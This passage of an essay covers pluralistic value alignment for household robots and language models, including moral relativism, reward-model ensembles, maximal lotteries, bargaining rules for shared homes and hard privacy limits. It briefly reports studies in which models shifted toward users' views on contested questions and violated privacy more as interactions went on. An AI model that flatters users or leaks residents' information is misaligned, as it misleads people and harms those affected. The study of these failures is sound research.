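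Wong goes further and allows that a community's fundamental standards can be wrong. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), he argues that morality's function is to promote cooperation and help individuals flourish, and that human nature limits how it can do this. For example, because people are partly self-interested, any adequate morality must expect them to return good for good. A community that left its old people lying on the floor because they were no longer useful would probably fail this test. Within such limits, there can be more than one true morality. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (2023), Wong contrasts traditions that put relationships and community first with those that put personal autonomy and rights first. The norm of looking in would fit the first kind, and the closed door would fit the second.

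Philippa Foot reached a similar position from the opposite direction. She thought some moral judgements are true everywhere, such as the judgement that the Nazi attempt to exterminate the Jews was wrong, but that others may be true by one society's standards and false by another's. On either philosopher's view, the company could condemn some local norms without insisting on the same rule for bedroom doors everywhere. Whether its robots should refuse to follow a bad norm is a separate question.

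Dissenters are a problem for Wong's theory. Reviewing *Natural Moralities* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Gowans imagines a few Confucian families in the largely individualistic United States. If the norms of the surrounding society determined what was true for them, their values would be mistaken merely because they were in the minority. Wong can answer that these families also belong to a Confucian tradition and are right by its standards. But most people belong to several groups, and Gowans finds that Wong does not explain what is true for someone whose groups conflict. If the answer depended on each person's mix of groups, relativism would come close to subjectivism, the view that moral truth varies from one individual to the next.

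The father could be in this position if he grew up in the first community and now lives in the second. No survey of either community can determine which one should count for him, but he could answer that himself in a minute.

Wong's evidence for relativism includes what he calls moral ambivalence, which happens when someone disagrees with another person but finds their view so reasonable that they doubt their own is the only right one. Gowans suspects that few people feel this way. *Moral Ambivalence, Relativism, and Pluralism* (2016) instead interprets ambivalence as the thought that two incompatible actions can both be permissible from a single point of view. That would make it evidence for pluralism, and the paper classifies Wong as a pluralist who believes in objective values. The difference matters to the company because, if both norms are permissible everywhere, it does nothing wrong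 by selling a willing customer in the second community a robot that looks in. If the closed-door norm is true for that community, the same robot would be helping its owner do something wrong.

The company can't expect its customers to agree on any of these theories. In experiments that Gowans describes, researchers told participants about two people who disagreed on a moral question and asked whether both could be right. Participants were more likely to say that only one could be right about robbery than about abortion, and more likely to say so when the two people shared a culture than when they came from very different ones. A customer may therefore think a neighbour is wrong to open a closed door but see nothing wrong with someone doing the same abroad.

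If the company is morally uncertain, it can try to hedge. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the closed-door norm is right everywhere and a 40% chance that the norm of looking in is, and that wrongly staying out would be ten times as bad as wrongly looking in. The expected badness is then 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for looking in and 0.4 × 10 = 4 for staying out, so its robots should look in, even though the company thinks the closed-door norm is more likely to be right. With these probabilities, they should look in whenever wrongly staying out is more than 1.5 times as bad as wrongly looking in.

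This calculation needs a common scale to compare how bad it is to violate privacy, if one view is right, with how bad it is to neglect safety, if the other is. Pluralists who think some options are incomparable will doubt that such a scale exists, and without one the figure of ten has no basis. The two sides also disagree about what the company would gain from more research. If the company is uncertain which norm is right, talking to more residents and carers might change its mind. If the norms are on a par, those conversations can reveal only what each resident prefers, which the robot can already act on.

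## Ways to represent plural values in a machine

A robot that gives each option a single score can only rate looking into the father's bedroom as better than staying out, worse, or equally good. If none of these describes the conflict between his safety and his privacy, its designers can replace the single score with a separate score for each value, a ranking that leaves some options uncompared, a set of reward models, or a probability distribution over reward models.

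### What each representation keeps and loses

Separate scores keep the reason for a conflict. Suppose the robot scores three options from 0 to 1 for safety and for privacy:

| Option | Safety | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Look in on the old wheels | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Look in on quiet wheels | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Stay out | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The robot can then report that looking in is safer and staying out is more private, but it still has to combine the scores to choose between them. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a function that does this a commensurating function. They want developers to state the function openly and publish the separate scores, so that other people can try a different trade-off. They acknowledge that using such a function is incompatible with the view that some values can't be traded off.

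In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh also point out that people find it easier to compare two options on one objective than overall, so separate scores for each objective may be easier to learn. Their team is developing small portfolios of policies that include one close to the best available for each of many trade-offs. A person could then pick a policy without first choosing a formula for weighing the objectives.

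A partial ranking leaves some pairs of options unranked. The simplest kind ranks one option above another only if it is at least as good for every value and better for at least one. Under this rule, quiet wheels rank above the old ones, but staying out is not ranked against either. This matches the family's judgement in the small-improvement argument, a judgement that no single score can reproduce.

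This ranking ignores how large the differences are. If the father's room is on fire, going in might score 1 for safety and 0.4 for privacy, while staying out scores 0 and 0.8, and the rule leaves even this pair unranked. It also ranks fewer pairs as the number of values grows. Among 20 options with independent random scores, an average of 3.6 have nothing ranked above them if there are two values, and 7.3 if there are three.

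Most preference data can't show which pairs of options a person hasn't ranked, because people have to pick one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) calls current alignment methods flawed from the start for this reason. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) takes a more qualified view. It models one person's priorities as a collection of rankings that may conflict, and derives restrictive conditions under which forced choices do no harm.

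Letting a language model leave a pair undecided can also cause errors. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave four models partial rankings and tested them on pairs whose order followed from those rankings. Adding the option "not enough information to decide" made three of the models less accurate, while Gemini still got every pair right.

A set of reward models can handle the fire case. Suppose one model gives safety a weight of 0.7 and privacy a weight of 0.3, and another reverses these weights. They differ on whether looking in on the old wheels ranks above staying out, but both rank quiet wheels above old ones. Both also rank going into the fire above staying out, though the model that favours privacy does so by only 0.58 to 0.56. If the robot ranks a pair only when all its models agree, it gets a partial ranking that takes the size of differences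 into account. But the set doesn't record how common each view is, so one unusual model can block a ranking that almost everybody accepts.

A probability distribution over reward models gives each model a weight, such as 60% for the one that rewards safety. It also keeps information that distributional preference learning loses, such as whether the people who like one option tend to dislike another.

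The designers still have to decide what the weights mean. A weight of 60% could be their confidence that a view is right, which more evidence might change. It could also be the share of people who hold the view, in which case the robot needs to find out whose room it is about to enter.

### Pairwise calibration

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, treat the weights as shares of people. Their set of models is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of options a and b,

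total weight of the models that score a above b = share of people who prefer a to b

Two models are enough for the allergy dinner. One has the majority's ranking and a weight of 60%, and the other has the minority's ranking and a weight of 40%. Together they match all three percentages in the raters' answers, which no single set of scores could do.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set can take an impractical amount of computation, but an approximate one needs few models. One way to build it is to draw k people at random and make one model from each person's preferences. If a share p of the population prefers a to b, the share among the k models will differ from p by an average squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). With 25 models, the average squared error is at most 0.01, which means a typical gap of at most 10 percentage points, whether the population is a thousand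 or a billion. The researchers also prove that developers can remove models with extreme views and lose little calibration.

In practice, nobody has each person's full preferences, so the researchers train the models one at a time on the share of raters who chose each answer. They train each new model mainly on the errors left by the earlier ones, then readjust all the weights. They tested this on four collections of chatbot answers, three of them with human raters. Two to four models matched the raters' shares better than any single model that always picks the same answer could, and the gains tapered off at about six models. That baseline is fairly easy to beat, because a model that always picks the majority's answer in effect predicts 100% agreement. If the raters split 60–40, its squared error is 0.16 at best.

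Calibration also doesn't show whether the same people hold two preferences. Suppose 60% of people want a robot to knock at the bedroom door and 60% want it to knock at the study door. These could be the same people, or 20% could want a knock at both doors, 40% only at the bedroom and 40% only at the study. A calibrated set could represent either population. If the robot learns that someone wants a knock at the bedroom door, it should also knock at the study door in the first population, but in the second there is only a one-in-three chance that they want it to. Halpern and colleagues accept that data without names can't settle this. They also note that matching people's preferences between pairs of options doesn't guarantee matching their favourites among three or more.

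### Three aims for a system that serves people who disagree

A developer with several reward models still has to decide how to use them. Sorensen and colleagues defined three aims for language models. A robot would have to adapt each of them because it can perform only one action at a time.

Overton pluralism means showing the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the political term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. If a user asked whether to tell a friend a painful truth, an Overton-pluralistic chatbot would set out the main defensible views instead of choosing one. Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and if they accept too many, the chatbot will give weak views the same standing as strong ones. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to give such answers,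 whereas an earlier system needed several models and another to summarise their answers.

A robot can't both enter a room and stay out of it, but it can describe the options before acting. Outside a closed door in the afternoon, it could ask whether to come in now or return later. Asking is also an action, though, and can have unwanted effects. At three in the morning, the question would wake the father, and asking the host whether to mention a guest's allergy would reveal the allergy to her.

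Steerable pluralism means faithfully following a chosen perspective, such as a person's values or a school of thought. This suits a robot best because it leads to a single action, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest it for agents that adapt to their users. The developer has to decide which perspectives to allow, and a robot whose picture of a perspective is too broad will stereotype the people who hold it. The tests in RobotValues suggest that many planners would not follow a chosen perspective reliably.

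Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population gives it. If 60% of that population would answer yes, the model answers yes 60% of the time. Social scientists can test a survey on such a model before paying to run it with people. For robots, Sorensen and colleagues suggest using it to predict what others will do, such as drivers on a road. They warn that a common answer may be harmful, and that randomness is undesirable when developers need tight control over behaviour.

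### Knocking on the door

Suppose 60% of people want a robot to knock before it enters and 40% find knocking annoying. The robot could handle this in three ways:

- If it always knocks, it suits 60% of people.
- If it knocks at random 60% of the time, it suits 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% on average, because its choice has nothing to do with who is in the room.
- If it knows what each person wants and acts on it, it suits everyone.

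The robot that knocks at random matches the population perfectly but gives the worst results. A robot should therefore represent disagreement accurately without choosing its actions at random to match it. For example, in a corridor where 90% of people keep right, a robot that always keeps right will clash with 10% of them, while one that copies their habits by keeping left a tenth of the time will clash with 18%.

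If the robot always knocks, the people who dislike knocking never get their way, which the average doesn't show. Knocking at random would spare them 40% of the time, so it spreads the annoyance more evenly. But when the robot can tell people apart, adapting to each person gives a better average and spreads the annoyance more evenly still.

A robot can adapt to each person's preference without being certain of it. Suppose 60% of people want a robot to knock before entering a room. Always knocking suits that 60%, so adapting to each person is better if the robot guesses correctly more than 60% of the time. If it guesses correctly 80% of the time, it suits 80% of people. But the two kinds of mistake may not be equally bad. If walking in on someone who wanted a knock is five times as bad as an unwanted knock, the robot should knock unless it is more than 83% sure that the person doesn't want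 it to.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, describe an extreme case in which half of users value only one response and half value only the other. Any fixed mixture of the two gives users an average value of ½, while a policy that can tell the two groups apart gives them 1. They also prove that adapting can't improve the worst-case guarantee if the information the system has about users is unrelated to what they want. For example, a robot that sorts people by nationality would gain little if people from each country were split 60–40 on whether it should knock.

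### When majorities go round in a circle

Adding a third option can leave the majority with no consistent ranking, even if every person has one. Suppose the robot can knock, call out from the corridor or come back later, and three equally large groups rank these as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Knock | Call out | Come back later |
| B | Call out | Come back later | Knock |
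| C | Come back later | Knock | Call out |

Two thirds of people prefer knocking to calling out, two thirds prefer calling out to coming back later, and two thirds prefer coming back later to knocking. This is a majority cycle, so whichever option the robot chooses, two thirds of people would prefer the same alternative.

When three options form a symmetric majority cycle, Borda's rule scores each at 0.5, so a single reward model should score them equally too. But random variation in the data will put one slightly ahead, and training can then make the model choose that option almost every time. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* with a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, and 2,048 artificial choices between three colours. When the choices came from a majority cycle, the standard method produced a model that always answered green,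 although there was no good reason to prefer it.

Their alternative is a maximal lottery. A lottery here means a probability for each option, and it is maximal if no other lottery beats it on average. Write M(a, b) for the share of people who prefer a to b minus the share who prefer b to a. A lottery p is maximal if, for every option b,

Σ p(a) M(a, b) ≥ 0, summing over every option a

In the cycle, every M is ⅓, −⅓ or 0. If each option has a probability of ⅓, the sum is zero for every option b, so no option beats the lottery. If knocking had a probability of ½ and the other two options ¼ each, coming back later would beat the lottery by ½ × ⅓ − ¼ × ⅓, or about 0.08. In Maura-Rivero and colleagues' experiment, the model trained to imitate a maximal lottery gave each colour in about a third of its answers.

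A maximal lottery doesn't generally choose actions in proportion to the size of the groups that favor them, although the equal split makes it look that way. If groups A, B and C made up 40%, 35% and 25% of people, a robot using the lottery would knock 50% of the time, call out 20% and come back later 30%. With only two options and a 60–40 split in favor of knocking, it would always knock. At the allergy dinner it would always interrupt, because 60% of raters prefer interrupting to each of the other actions. Maximal lotteries can be random only when no option beats each of the others by majority, so they don't generally protect minorities.

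### Nash learning and its guarantee

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and others proposed in 2023, applies this idea to training. Developers have a policy compete against versions of itself instead of fitting scores. The policy wins a round if people would prefer its action to its opponent's, and training continues until no other policy would win more than half its rounds against it on average. If the list of options is fixed and the policy doesn't have to stay close to the starting policy, the result is a maximal lottery.

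Maximal lotteries reach the lower limit on distortion for one answer per person, as Gölz and colleagues prove in a few lines. As before, people value options between 0 and 1, g is the function in the Bradley-Terry formula, and η measures how reliably they choose what they value more. If someone values the lottery's action at u and the best option at v, the chance that they pick the lottery's action minus the chance that they pick the best option is at most

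(η/2)u − (2g(η) − 1)v

Because nothing beats the lottery, this difference must average at least zero across the population. At η = 5 the bound is 2.5u − 0.987v, so the lottery gives people on average at least 0.987/2.5, or about 39%, of the best option's value. Nash learning keeps this guarantee even when the policy must stay near its starting point.

A method can meet a guarantee about the average person while some groups fare badly. Brodkey and colleagues used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one choice per person, and looked at six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age, coffee expertise and having children. For each group, they divided the average rating under the best single lottery over the coffees for that group by the average rating the group got, so a lower ratio is better. For the worst-served group, the ratio was 1.28 with Nash learning for the whole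 population and 1.08 with a new method that adapts to people's groups.

Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so the worst-served group would have been better off with random coffee than with one lottery learned for everyone. All the lotteries had to stay fairly close to even odds, so the differences could be larger without that limit. The new method's guarantee gets stronger when a group's members share a favourite, so the method is most useful when group membership helps predict what people want.

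### The objection to random conduct at home

People need to predict what a machine near them will do, and someone in the bath can't tell from a guarantee about averages whether the robot will knock. Random behaviour also makes the robot harder to correct. If the father complains about it calling out and it knocks the next night, he may think it has learned from his complaint when it has only picked a different option at random.

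Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, defend maximal lotteries but agree that they don't suit every decision. Choosing a president by lottery would be highly controversial, while colleagues who vote every day on where to have lunch might welcome it. Repetition matters because bad draws even out over many lunches. By this standard, a lottery might be fine for choosing music but would be a poor way to decide whether to announce an allergy, since that decision may come up only once.

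The paper also points out that the probabilities can stand for shares of time. Instead of drawing at random, the robot could knock on one visit, call out on the next and come back later on the third. Over nine visits, random draws would leave out at least one of the three options about 8% of the time, while a rota would use each of them three times. A rota would also let everyone see in advance what the robot was going to do.

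Lotteries still have an advantage that a designer may want. Brandl and colleagues prove that, given a few basic requirements, maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets two conditions: if two separate groups of voters would choose the same lottery, the combined group must choose it too, and adding variants of one option must not change the chances of the others. No rule without randomness meets both. The second condition would help with near-duplicate options, but Halpern and colleagues note in a later survey that it works only for exact copies. Even a tiny difference between two versions can change the lottery, so a robot with dozens of similar paths to a chair gets less protection than the theorem suggests.

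Majority cycles may be rare enough that a home robot seldom needs a lottery. In simulations that Brandl and colleagues cite, 15 voters had a clear majority winner 98% of the time with three options, but only 59% with fifty. A designer could therefore make cycles rarer by asking people to compare a few distinct actions instead of many variations.

### Training models to match survey answers

Distributional pluralism has made some progress in language models. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues found that the usual training on human feedback tended to make models' answers less like the public's. For Gemma 7B, the distance from Americans' survey answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 is a perfect match.

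Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, directly on the percentages of Americans who gave each answer to questions about politics, religion and culture. On questions the model had not seen, training reduced the average gap between its answers and the public's from 0.22 to 0.13, using a measure that accounts for how far apart the answer options are. A simpler adjustment, which changed how evenly the model spread its answers by the same amount for every question, reduced the gap only to 0.17.

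The training helped with new topics only when they were related to the ones it covered, as politics is to trust in institutions. Open-ended questions were also harder. Jo used questions from the quiz show *Family Feud*, in which contestants guess what 100 people said when asked, for example, to name something people read besides books. Before training, none of the model's answers matched any respondent's on about 30% of questions. After training, this was still true for about 20% of new questions. This version of the model also became somewhat worse at creative writing.

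With data about robots in homes, a household robot could use a model that matches the public's answers as its starting guess about a guest's preferences. The robot would still need another way to decide what to do when the guest disagrees with the host.

### Stating a disagreement and revising for reasons

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that a system can match the whole population's views and still tell each person only what they want to hear. If a chatbot agrees with every user, its answers together will be as varied as its users' opinions, but no user will encounter an opinion other than their own. They argue that this can happen under all three of Sorensen and colleagues' aims, because each concerns the range of a system's answers rather than how it handles a disagreement with a user.

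Under a proposal called pluralistic repair, a system should say when a view is one of several reasonable ones, and point out when a user's view conflicts with others instead of playing down the conflict. It should also change its position in response to new evidence or arguments, but not because the user insists or gets annoyed. Suppose a daughter tells a robot to check on her father every night. The robot could say that he has asked for privacy, and that people disagree about whether his privacy or his safety matters more. If she answers that he fell on Tuesday, the robot has a reason to reconsider, but it learns nothing new about the conflict if she only repeats the instruction more loudly.

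Vishwarupe and colleagues devised a score for this and tried it on two language models that are now old, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (198 test cases) and GPT-4o (100). Both tended to shift towards the user's view on contested questions, and scored poorly on whether they had changed position for good reasons. The researchers present this as a small illustration, and acknowledge that somebody has to decide what counts as a good reason and that people with different values may disagree about that too.

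The proposal could be dangerous if applied to a robot without changes. If the father shouts at the robot to get out of his room, it should leave at once, without waiting for an argument. Insistence is also good evidence about a person's own preferences, since someone who objects five times probably cares more than one who objects once. It is much weaker evidence about what other people want or which value matters more.

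The robot can respect both points by keeping its actions separate from its records. It can leave the room immediately and record that the father strongly objects, without deleting the daughter's worry about falls or concluding that safety no longer matters. The next morning it can tell them both that their instructions conflict. If it kept only a single score for entering the room, his shouting would have lowered that score, and the robot would have no record of the disagreement to show them.

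## Deciding for people who share a robot

Even a robot that has learned what each person wants can't satisfy two people who want incompatible things from it at the same time. If a father wants it out of his bedroom tonight and his daughter wants it to check on him, it has to disappoint one of them. It also has little feedback from a guest, and on a crowded pavement it may be in the way of fifty strangers who have given it none.

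Some conflicts disappear when somebody finds a better option. *You Can't Just Automate It* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of energy use in 21 Taiwanese families, describes a mother whose older son gets hot at night and whose younger son gets cold. She keeps the air conditioning moderate, gives the younger boy a thick blanket, and lets the older one point a fan at himself until he falls asleep. A robot should look for arrangements like this first, but it needs some rule for the conflicts that remain.

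### Eight rules for one free hour

Suppose a husband and wife are expecting guests and their robot has an hour to spare. Each pair of numbers shows what an option is worth to him and to her, where 0 means no help at all:

- Cooking with him for the whole hour is worth (10, 2).
- Splitting the hour between the kitchen and her study is worth (6, 5).
- Cleaning her study for the whole hour is worth (1, 9).

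| Rule | What the robot does | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the owner's command | Cooks, if the husband owns it | Who the owner is |
| Follow the majority | Nothing yet, because the vote is tied | Each person's favourite |
| Maximise total welfare | Cooks (12, against 11 and 10) | How one person's gain compares with another's |
| Help the worst-off | Splits the hour (a minimum of 5, against 2 and 1) | Who is worse off under each option |
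| Nash bargaining | Splits the hour (a product of 30, against 20 and 9) | How each person values the options, and what each gets if they can't agree |
| Take turns | Cooks today, cleans the study next time | Whose turn it is |
| Follow local custom | Whatever people there expect | What the custom is |
| Ask | Whatever the couple agree on | How to reach both of them in time |

Obeying the owner makes a robot predictable and makes it clear who is responsible for it. But the owner may not be the person with the most to lose. *COMMET* (2025) describes a home robot that uses a milder version of this rule. If another person gives it a command in the middle of a task, a language model uses five earlier cases to predict how the robot's own user would want to resolve the conflict. The other person's wishes therefore count only as much as the user would want them to.

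Majority voting can't settle a dispute between two people, and in a larger household it may repeatedly overrule the person with the most at stake. If three flatmates want the robot to vacuum at midnight, they will outvote the fourth every time, even though she gets up at five. Following local custom works best among strangers. A robot can't poll fifty pedestrians, but most of them already expect it to keep to the side of the pavement that people there normally use. Custom works less well inside a home, where it may be that the husband decides for everyone.

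The mathematician John Nash proposed his bargaining rule in 1950. It picks the option with the largest value of

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u is what a person gets from the option and d is their fallback, meaning what they get if the two fail to agree. In the table both fallbacks are zero, so the rule picks the option with the highest Nash welfare, the measure that drops sharply if anyone gets very little.

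Taking turns does at least as well as splitting the hour in this example. If he gets the whole hour one evening and she gets it the next, each averages 5.5. The total is the same as for splitting the hour, but the minimum is higher (5.5 against 5), and so is the product (30.25 against 30). The robot also doesn't need to know the numbers. But taking turns works only if the decision comes up repeatedly and matters about equally each time.

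People may also judge a rota before the turns have evened out. *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reports a study of 40 people in which a robot acted unfairly either early or late in a session, favouring either the participant or another robot. Participants' judgements of the robot's fairness changed during the session and depended partly on when it acted unfairly. Someone whose turn comes second may therefore feel cheated at first.

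### Comparing two people's satisfaction

If the wife's numbers double to 4, 10 and 18, the totals become 14, 16 and 19, and the rule that maximises total welfare switches from cooking to cleaning her study. The products also double, to 40, 60 and 18, so Nash bargaining still splits the hour.

Whether the switch is a mistake depends on why her numbers doubled. If she only changed her scale, like someone measuring in feet instead of metres, the robot's choice shouldn't change. But if dust sets off her asthma, and a clean study matters twice as much to her as the robot had assumed, the switch makes sense. Adding up satisfaction requires a unit that means the same for both people. Nash bargaining doesn't need such a unit, but it can't account for good evidence that one person has far more at stake.

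The rule of helping the worst-off also depends on how the two people's numbers are compared. Doubling her numbers doesn't change its choice, but quadrupling them would make cooking worth (10, 8) and splitting the hour (6, 20). The rule would then have the robot cook, because the worse-off person would get 8 from cooking and only 6 from the split. Larger numbers for her therefore favour his preferred option under the worst-off rule, but hers under total welfare. The split never has the greatest total. Cooking does until her numbers grow by a factor of about 1.29, and cleaning the study does after that.

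A robot can't tell from ratings alone whether someone feels strongly or just tends to give high ratings. It could rescale each person's ratings so that their favorite option scores 1 and their least favorite scores 0. In the original example, cooking and cleaning would then tie at 1, and the split would score 0.98. But this assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, which is false when one person would lose a night's sleep and the other slightly prefers a different song. Evidence from outside the ratings, such as an asthma diagnosis, is a better basis for comparing how much each person has at stake.

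Nash bargaining has its own problem, which is that the result depends on each person's fallback, or what they get without an agreement. Suppose the husband can cook fairly well alone, so his fallback is worth 5. Having the robot cook then gains him 5 and splitting the hour gains him 1, while having it clean the study would leave him worse off than no deal. Multiplying his gains by his spouse's gives 5 × 2 = 10 for cooking and 1 × 5 = 5 for the split, so the robot cooks. The rule favors whoever needs an agreement less. That may be acceptable between spouses, but a live-in carer who could lose her job by objecting has a very poor fallback, so the rule would favor her employer.

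People can also exaggerate their preferences. If the robot adds up ratings, the wife can get her way by doubling hers. Doubling doesn't work under Nash bargaining, but she could claim that cooking is worth 0 to her and the split is worth only 1. The products would then be 0 for cooking, 6 for the split and 9 for cleaning her study, so the robot would clean her study.

### Who sets the default in a shared home

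Some households already argue about connected devices. Of the 508 people who answered a survey for *You, Me, and IoT* (2020), 14% said members of their household disagreed about whether to have such products at all. There is little research on how to settle these arguments. *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023) mentions only a few preliminary works on resolving conflicts rather than detecting them.

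The Taiwanese study shows what happens when a household hasn't agreed on a rule. Hong and colleagues toured each home, interviewed parents and children separately, and then had them design devices together. In one family, the husband capped the water heater at 42°C to save energy, and his wife raised it to 50°C in winter. He kept turning it back down, and she sometimes found out only after she had undressed. Eventually she gave in and got used to resetting it before each shower.

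The person who configured a device often ended up deciding for everyone. One father told the researchers that "the best way is no communication", because his devices could act without discussion. He sometimes disabled a wall control so that his wife couldn't turn on the lights by voice, and she thought the voice assistant was broken. In another family, control depended by accident on whose speech Google Home recognized best. It recognized an eight-year-old boy's speech best and his mother's worst, so she asked him to repeat her commands.

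Every family had a child between 7 and 12, and the only robots they reported were vacuum cleaners, in four of the homes. Still, a robot's settings could easily turn one person's preference into a household rule in the same way, and the robot might make this harder to notice. When one mother asked her son whether a robot would be better than she was at reminding him about the air conditioning, he said yes, "because it is not a person." If a robot gave the reminders, a rule his mother chose might seem to him like a neutral fact about the house.

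Inflexible people have a further advantage if a robot tries to minimise complaints. The 2023 survey gives the example of one resident who always watches the same channel on Sunday evenings and another who doesn't mind what is on. Only the first will complain if the wrong programme is showing, so the robot will learn to serve him, even though the other resident may have preferences that she has stopped mentioning.

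Hong and colleagues suggest that a shared system should show who changed a setting, why, and whose comfort it serves, and that defaults should expire unless the family confirms them again. Neither measure would settle whose preference should prevail, but both would have made it harder for the father to disable the wall control without his wife knowing. One mother doubted that technology could do more than help. When everyone wants to control the same device, she asked, "who should it listen to?" She answered that the family has to agree first.

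### Robots that weigh competing wishes

Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) designed a robot that weighs people's reasons instead of their ratings. Their *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* is about a robot that tests how frail older patients are. If something goes wrong during a test, the caregiver may want to repeat it while the patient does not, or the other way round. The robot gives every reason a starting strength between 0 and 1 and calculates E, the total strength of the reasons for repeating minus the total strength of those against. An option that starts at 0.5 then ends up at

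0.5 + 0.5 × E²/(1 + E²) if E is positive
0.5 − 0.5 × E²/(1 + E²) if E is negative

In one example, the caregiver gives two reasons for repeating the test: the robot sometimes measures badly, and patients deserve a second chance. The patient gives one reason against, that he is short of time. Each reason has a strength of 0.5, so E, the total strength for minus the total strength against, is 0.5. Repeating scores 0.6 and not repeating scores 0.4, so the robot would repeat the test. Then the patient loses his balance, which adds the risk of a fall as a reason against, with a strength of 0.6. E drops to −0.1. Repeating now scores 0.495 and not repeating scores 0.505, so the robot decides not to repeat the test.

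Anyone can inspect this calculation and see which reason decided the outcome, which is an advantage over a learned score. But counting reasons favors people who list more of them. The caregiver's two reasons overlap considerably, yet together they outweigh the patient's one, much as near-copies of an option can distort a vote.

The robot's decision also depends heavily on which reasons it is given. Civit and colleagues gave all reasons equal starting strength and calculated the result for every possible combination of them. When the caregiver wanted to repeat the test and the patient did not, the robot sided with the patient in 83% of combinations and with the caregiver in 13%. Without the reasons about falling, the figures were 50% and 39%. When the patient was the one who wanted to repeat the test, the robot sided with the patient in only 2% of combinations. These percentages don't predict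 what would happen in a clinic, because some combinations may never occur there. The researchers collected the reasons from patients and health professionals but have not yet tested the system in real use.

They also warn that giving extra weight to a caregiver's medical reasons could improve decisions but reduce the patient's autonomy. In interviews for *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025), several caregivers wanted the final say over an older relative's AI agent, especially when its decisions affected them. A 69-year-old man with memory problems instead imagined the family settling its differences first and then giving the agent one agreed set of instructions. The agent would not have to choose sides, but he might not have much influence in the family's discussion.

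Sometimes a person with a stake in what a robot learns isn't present. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) reports that care-home residents seemed willing to let a robot know about their hobbies and former jobs for small talk, but all the relatives in the study disliked the idea of giving it information about the resident's family. If a resident tells the robot about her son's divorce, she is sharing his personal information as well as her own.

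General-purpose AI models still have difficulty with shared homes. Kim and colleagues' simulated household benchmark, LUDIUS, includes 100 episodes with several people, covering surprise presents and shared tasks as well as conflicts. Every model tested did worst on this set. GPT-6 Astra passed 77% of the episodes, and the other recent commercial models passed 62–71%. In the episodes about ordinary household life, models recalled facts about residents well (87%) but were much worse at working out what each resident knew or believed (66%), which a mediator has to do.

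To pass a conflict episode, the robot usually has to tell people about the conflict and suggest a compromise or an order for handling their requests. In one episode, Margaret asks the robot to leave a notebook open because she is still checking plans, and Arthur then asks it to bring him the notebook. The robot passes if it leaves the notebook where it is, explains why, and offers an alternative, such as Arthur reading it there. This is sensible, but it builds in a rule that the person already using something keeps it. A high score therefore shows both that a model can mediate and that its choices match the designers' view of who should get their way.

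*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models that served several users with different aims and levels of authority. The models did not prioritize consistently when the users' aims conflicted, and they violated privacy more often as the interaction went on. The scenarios were synthetic and involved no robots, but a household robot would have to protect its residents' privacy for years.

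### Limits that no preference can override

One of the patient's possible reasons in the frailty study is that he doesn't feel safe doing the physical tests. It seems wrong that he should need enough points to win. If he understands the situation and refuses, the robot should stop, however many good reasons the caregiver has. Such limits form the floor, which no user's or community's preferences may override and which removes options before any rule for sharing the robot applies.

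Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a similar order for language models in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*. Hard limits on matters such as safety and privacy come first. If important facts are missing, the model asks for them, declines to answer or passes the case to someone else. Only lasting disagreement calls for presenting several positions, adapting to a person's situation or letting the people affected decide together. They object to a single score partly because a high value on one dimension can hide a serious violation on another. A robot that combined everything into one score might film a stranger in the bathroom because its owner strongly wanted the footage.

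Suppose two parents ask the robot to tell them when their 24-year-old daughter goes out, who visits her and when she comes home. They own the robot, they outnumber her, and custom may be on their side. They may also gain more peace of mind than she loses in privacy, at least by their own estimate. Nash bargaining might not protect her either, because if her parents would otherwise keep her at home, she gains by agreeing to be monitored.

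This case resembles that of the father at night, because in both someone wants to watch an adult relative for safety. If a relative's worry were enough to override the father's refusal, it would also be enough to override the daughter's. Treating them differently could be justified by whether each can understand the risk and decide, how likely and serious the harm is, and whether something less intrusive would work, such as an alarm that the father triggers himself. Who is older and who paid for the robot shouldn't matter.

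A plausible limit is that a robot doesn't report on an adult who is capable of deciding and has refused to be monitored. This limit matters even though the parents could buy a camera instead, because a robot that moves from room to room, recognises faces and hears conversations can monitor her far more closely than a camera by the front door.

**Ranking by sex or caste.** A family might tell the robot to serve men before women, or to give a cleaner from a lower caste a separate cup. The Korean family in LUDIUS also ranked people by serving elders first, and few would want a robot to refuse that. One difference is that anyone who lives long enough becomes an elder, while sex and caste usually fix a person's rank for life. The effect on people also matters, since giving the cleaner a separate cup treats her as unclean, whereas being served second means waiting a few minutes.

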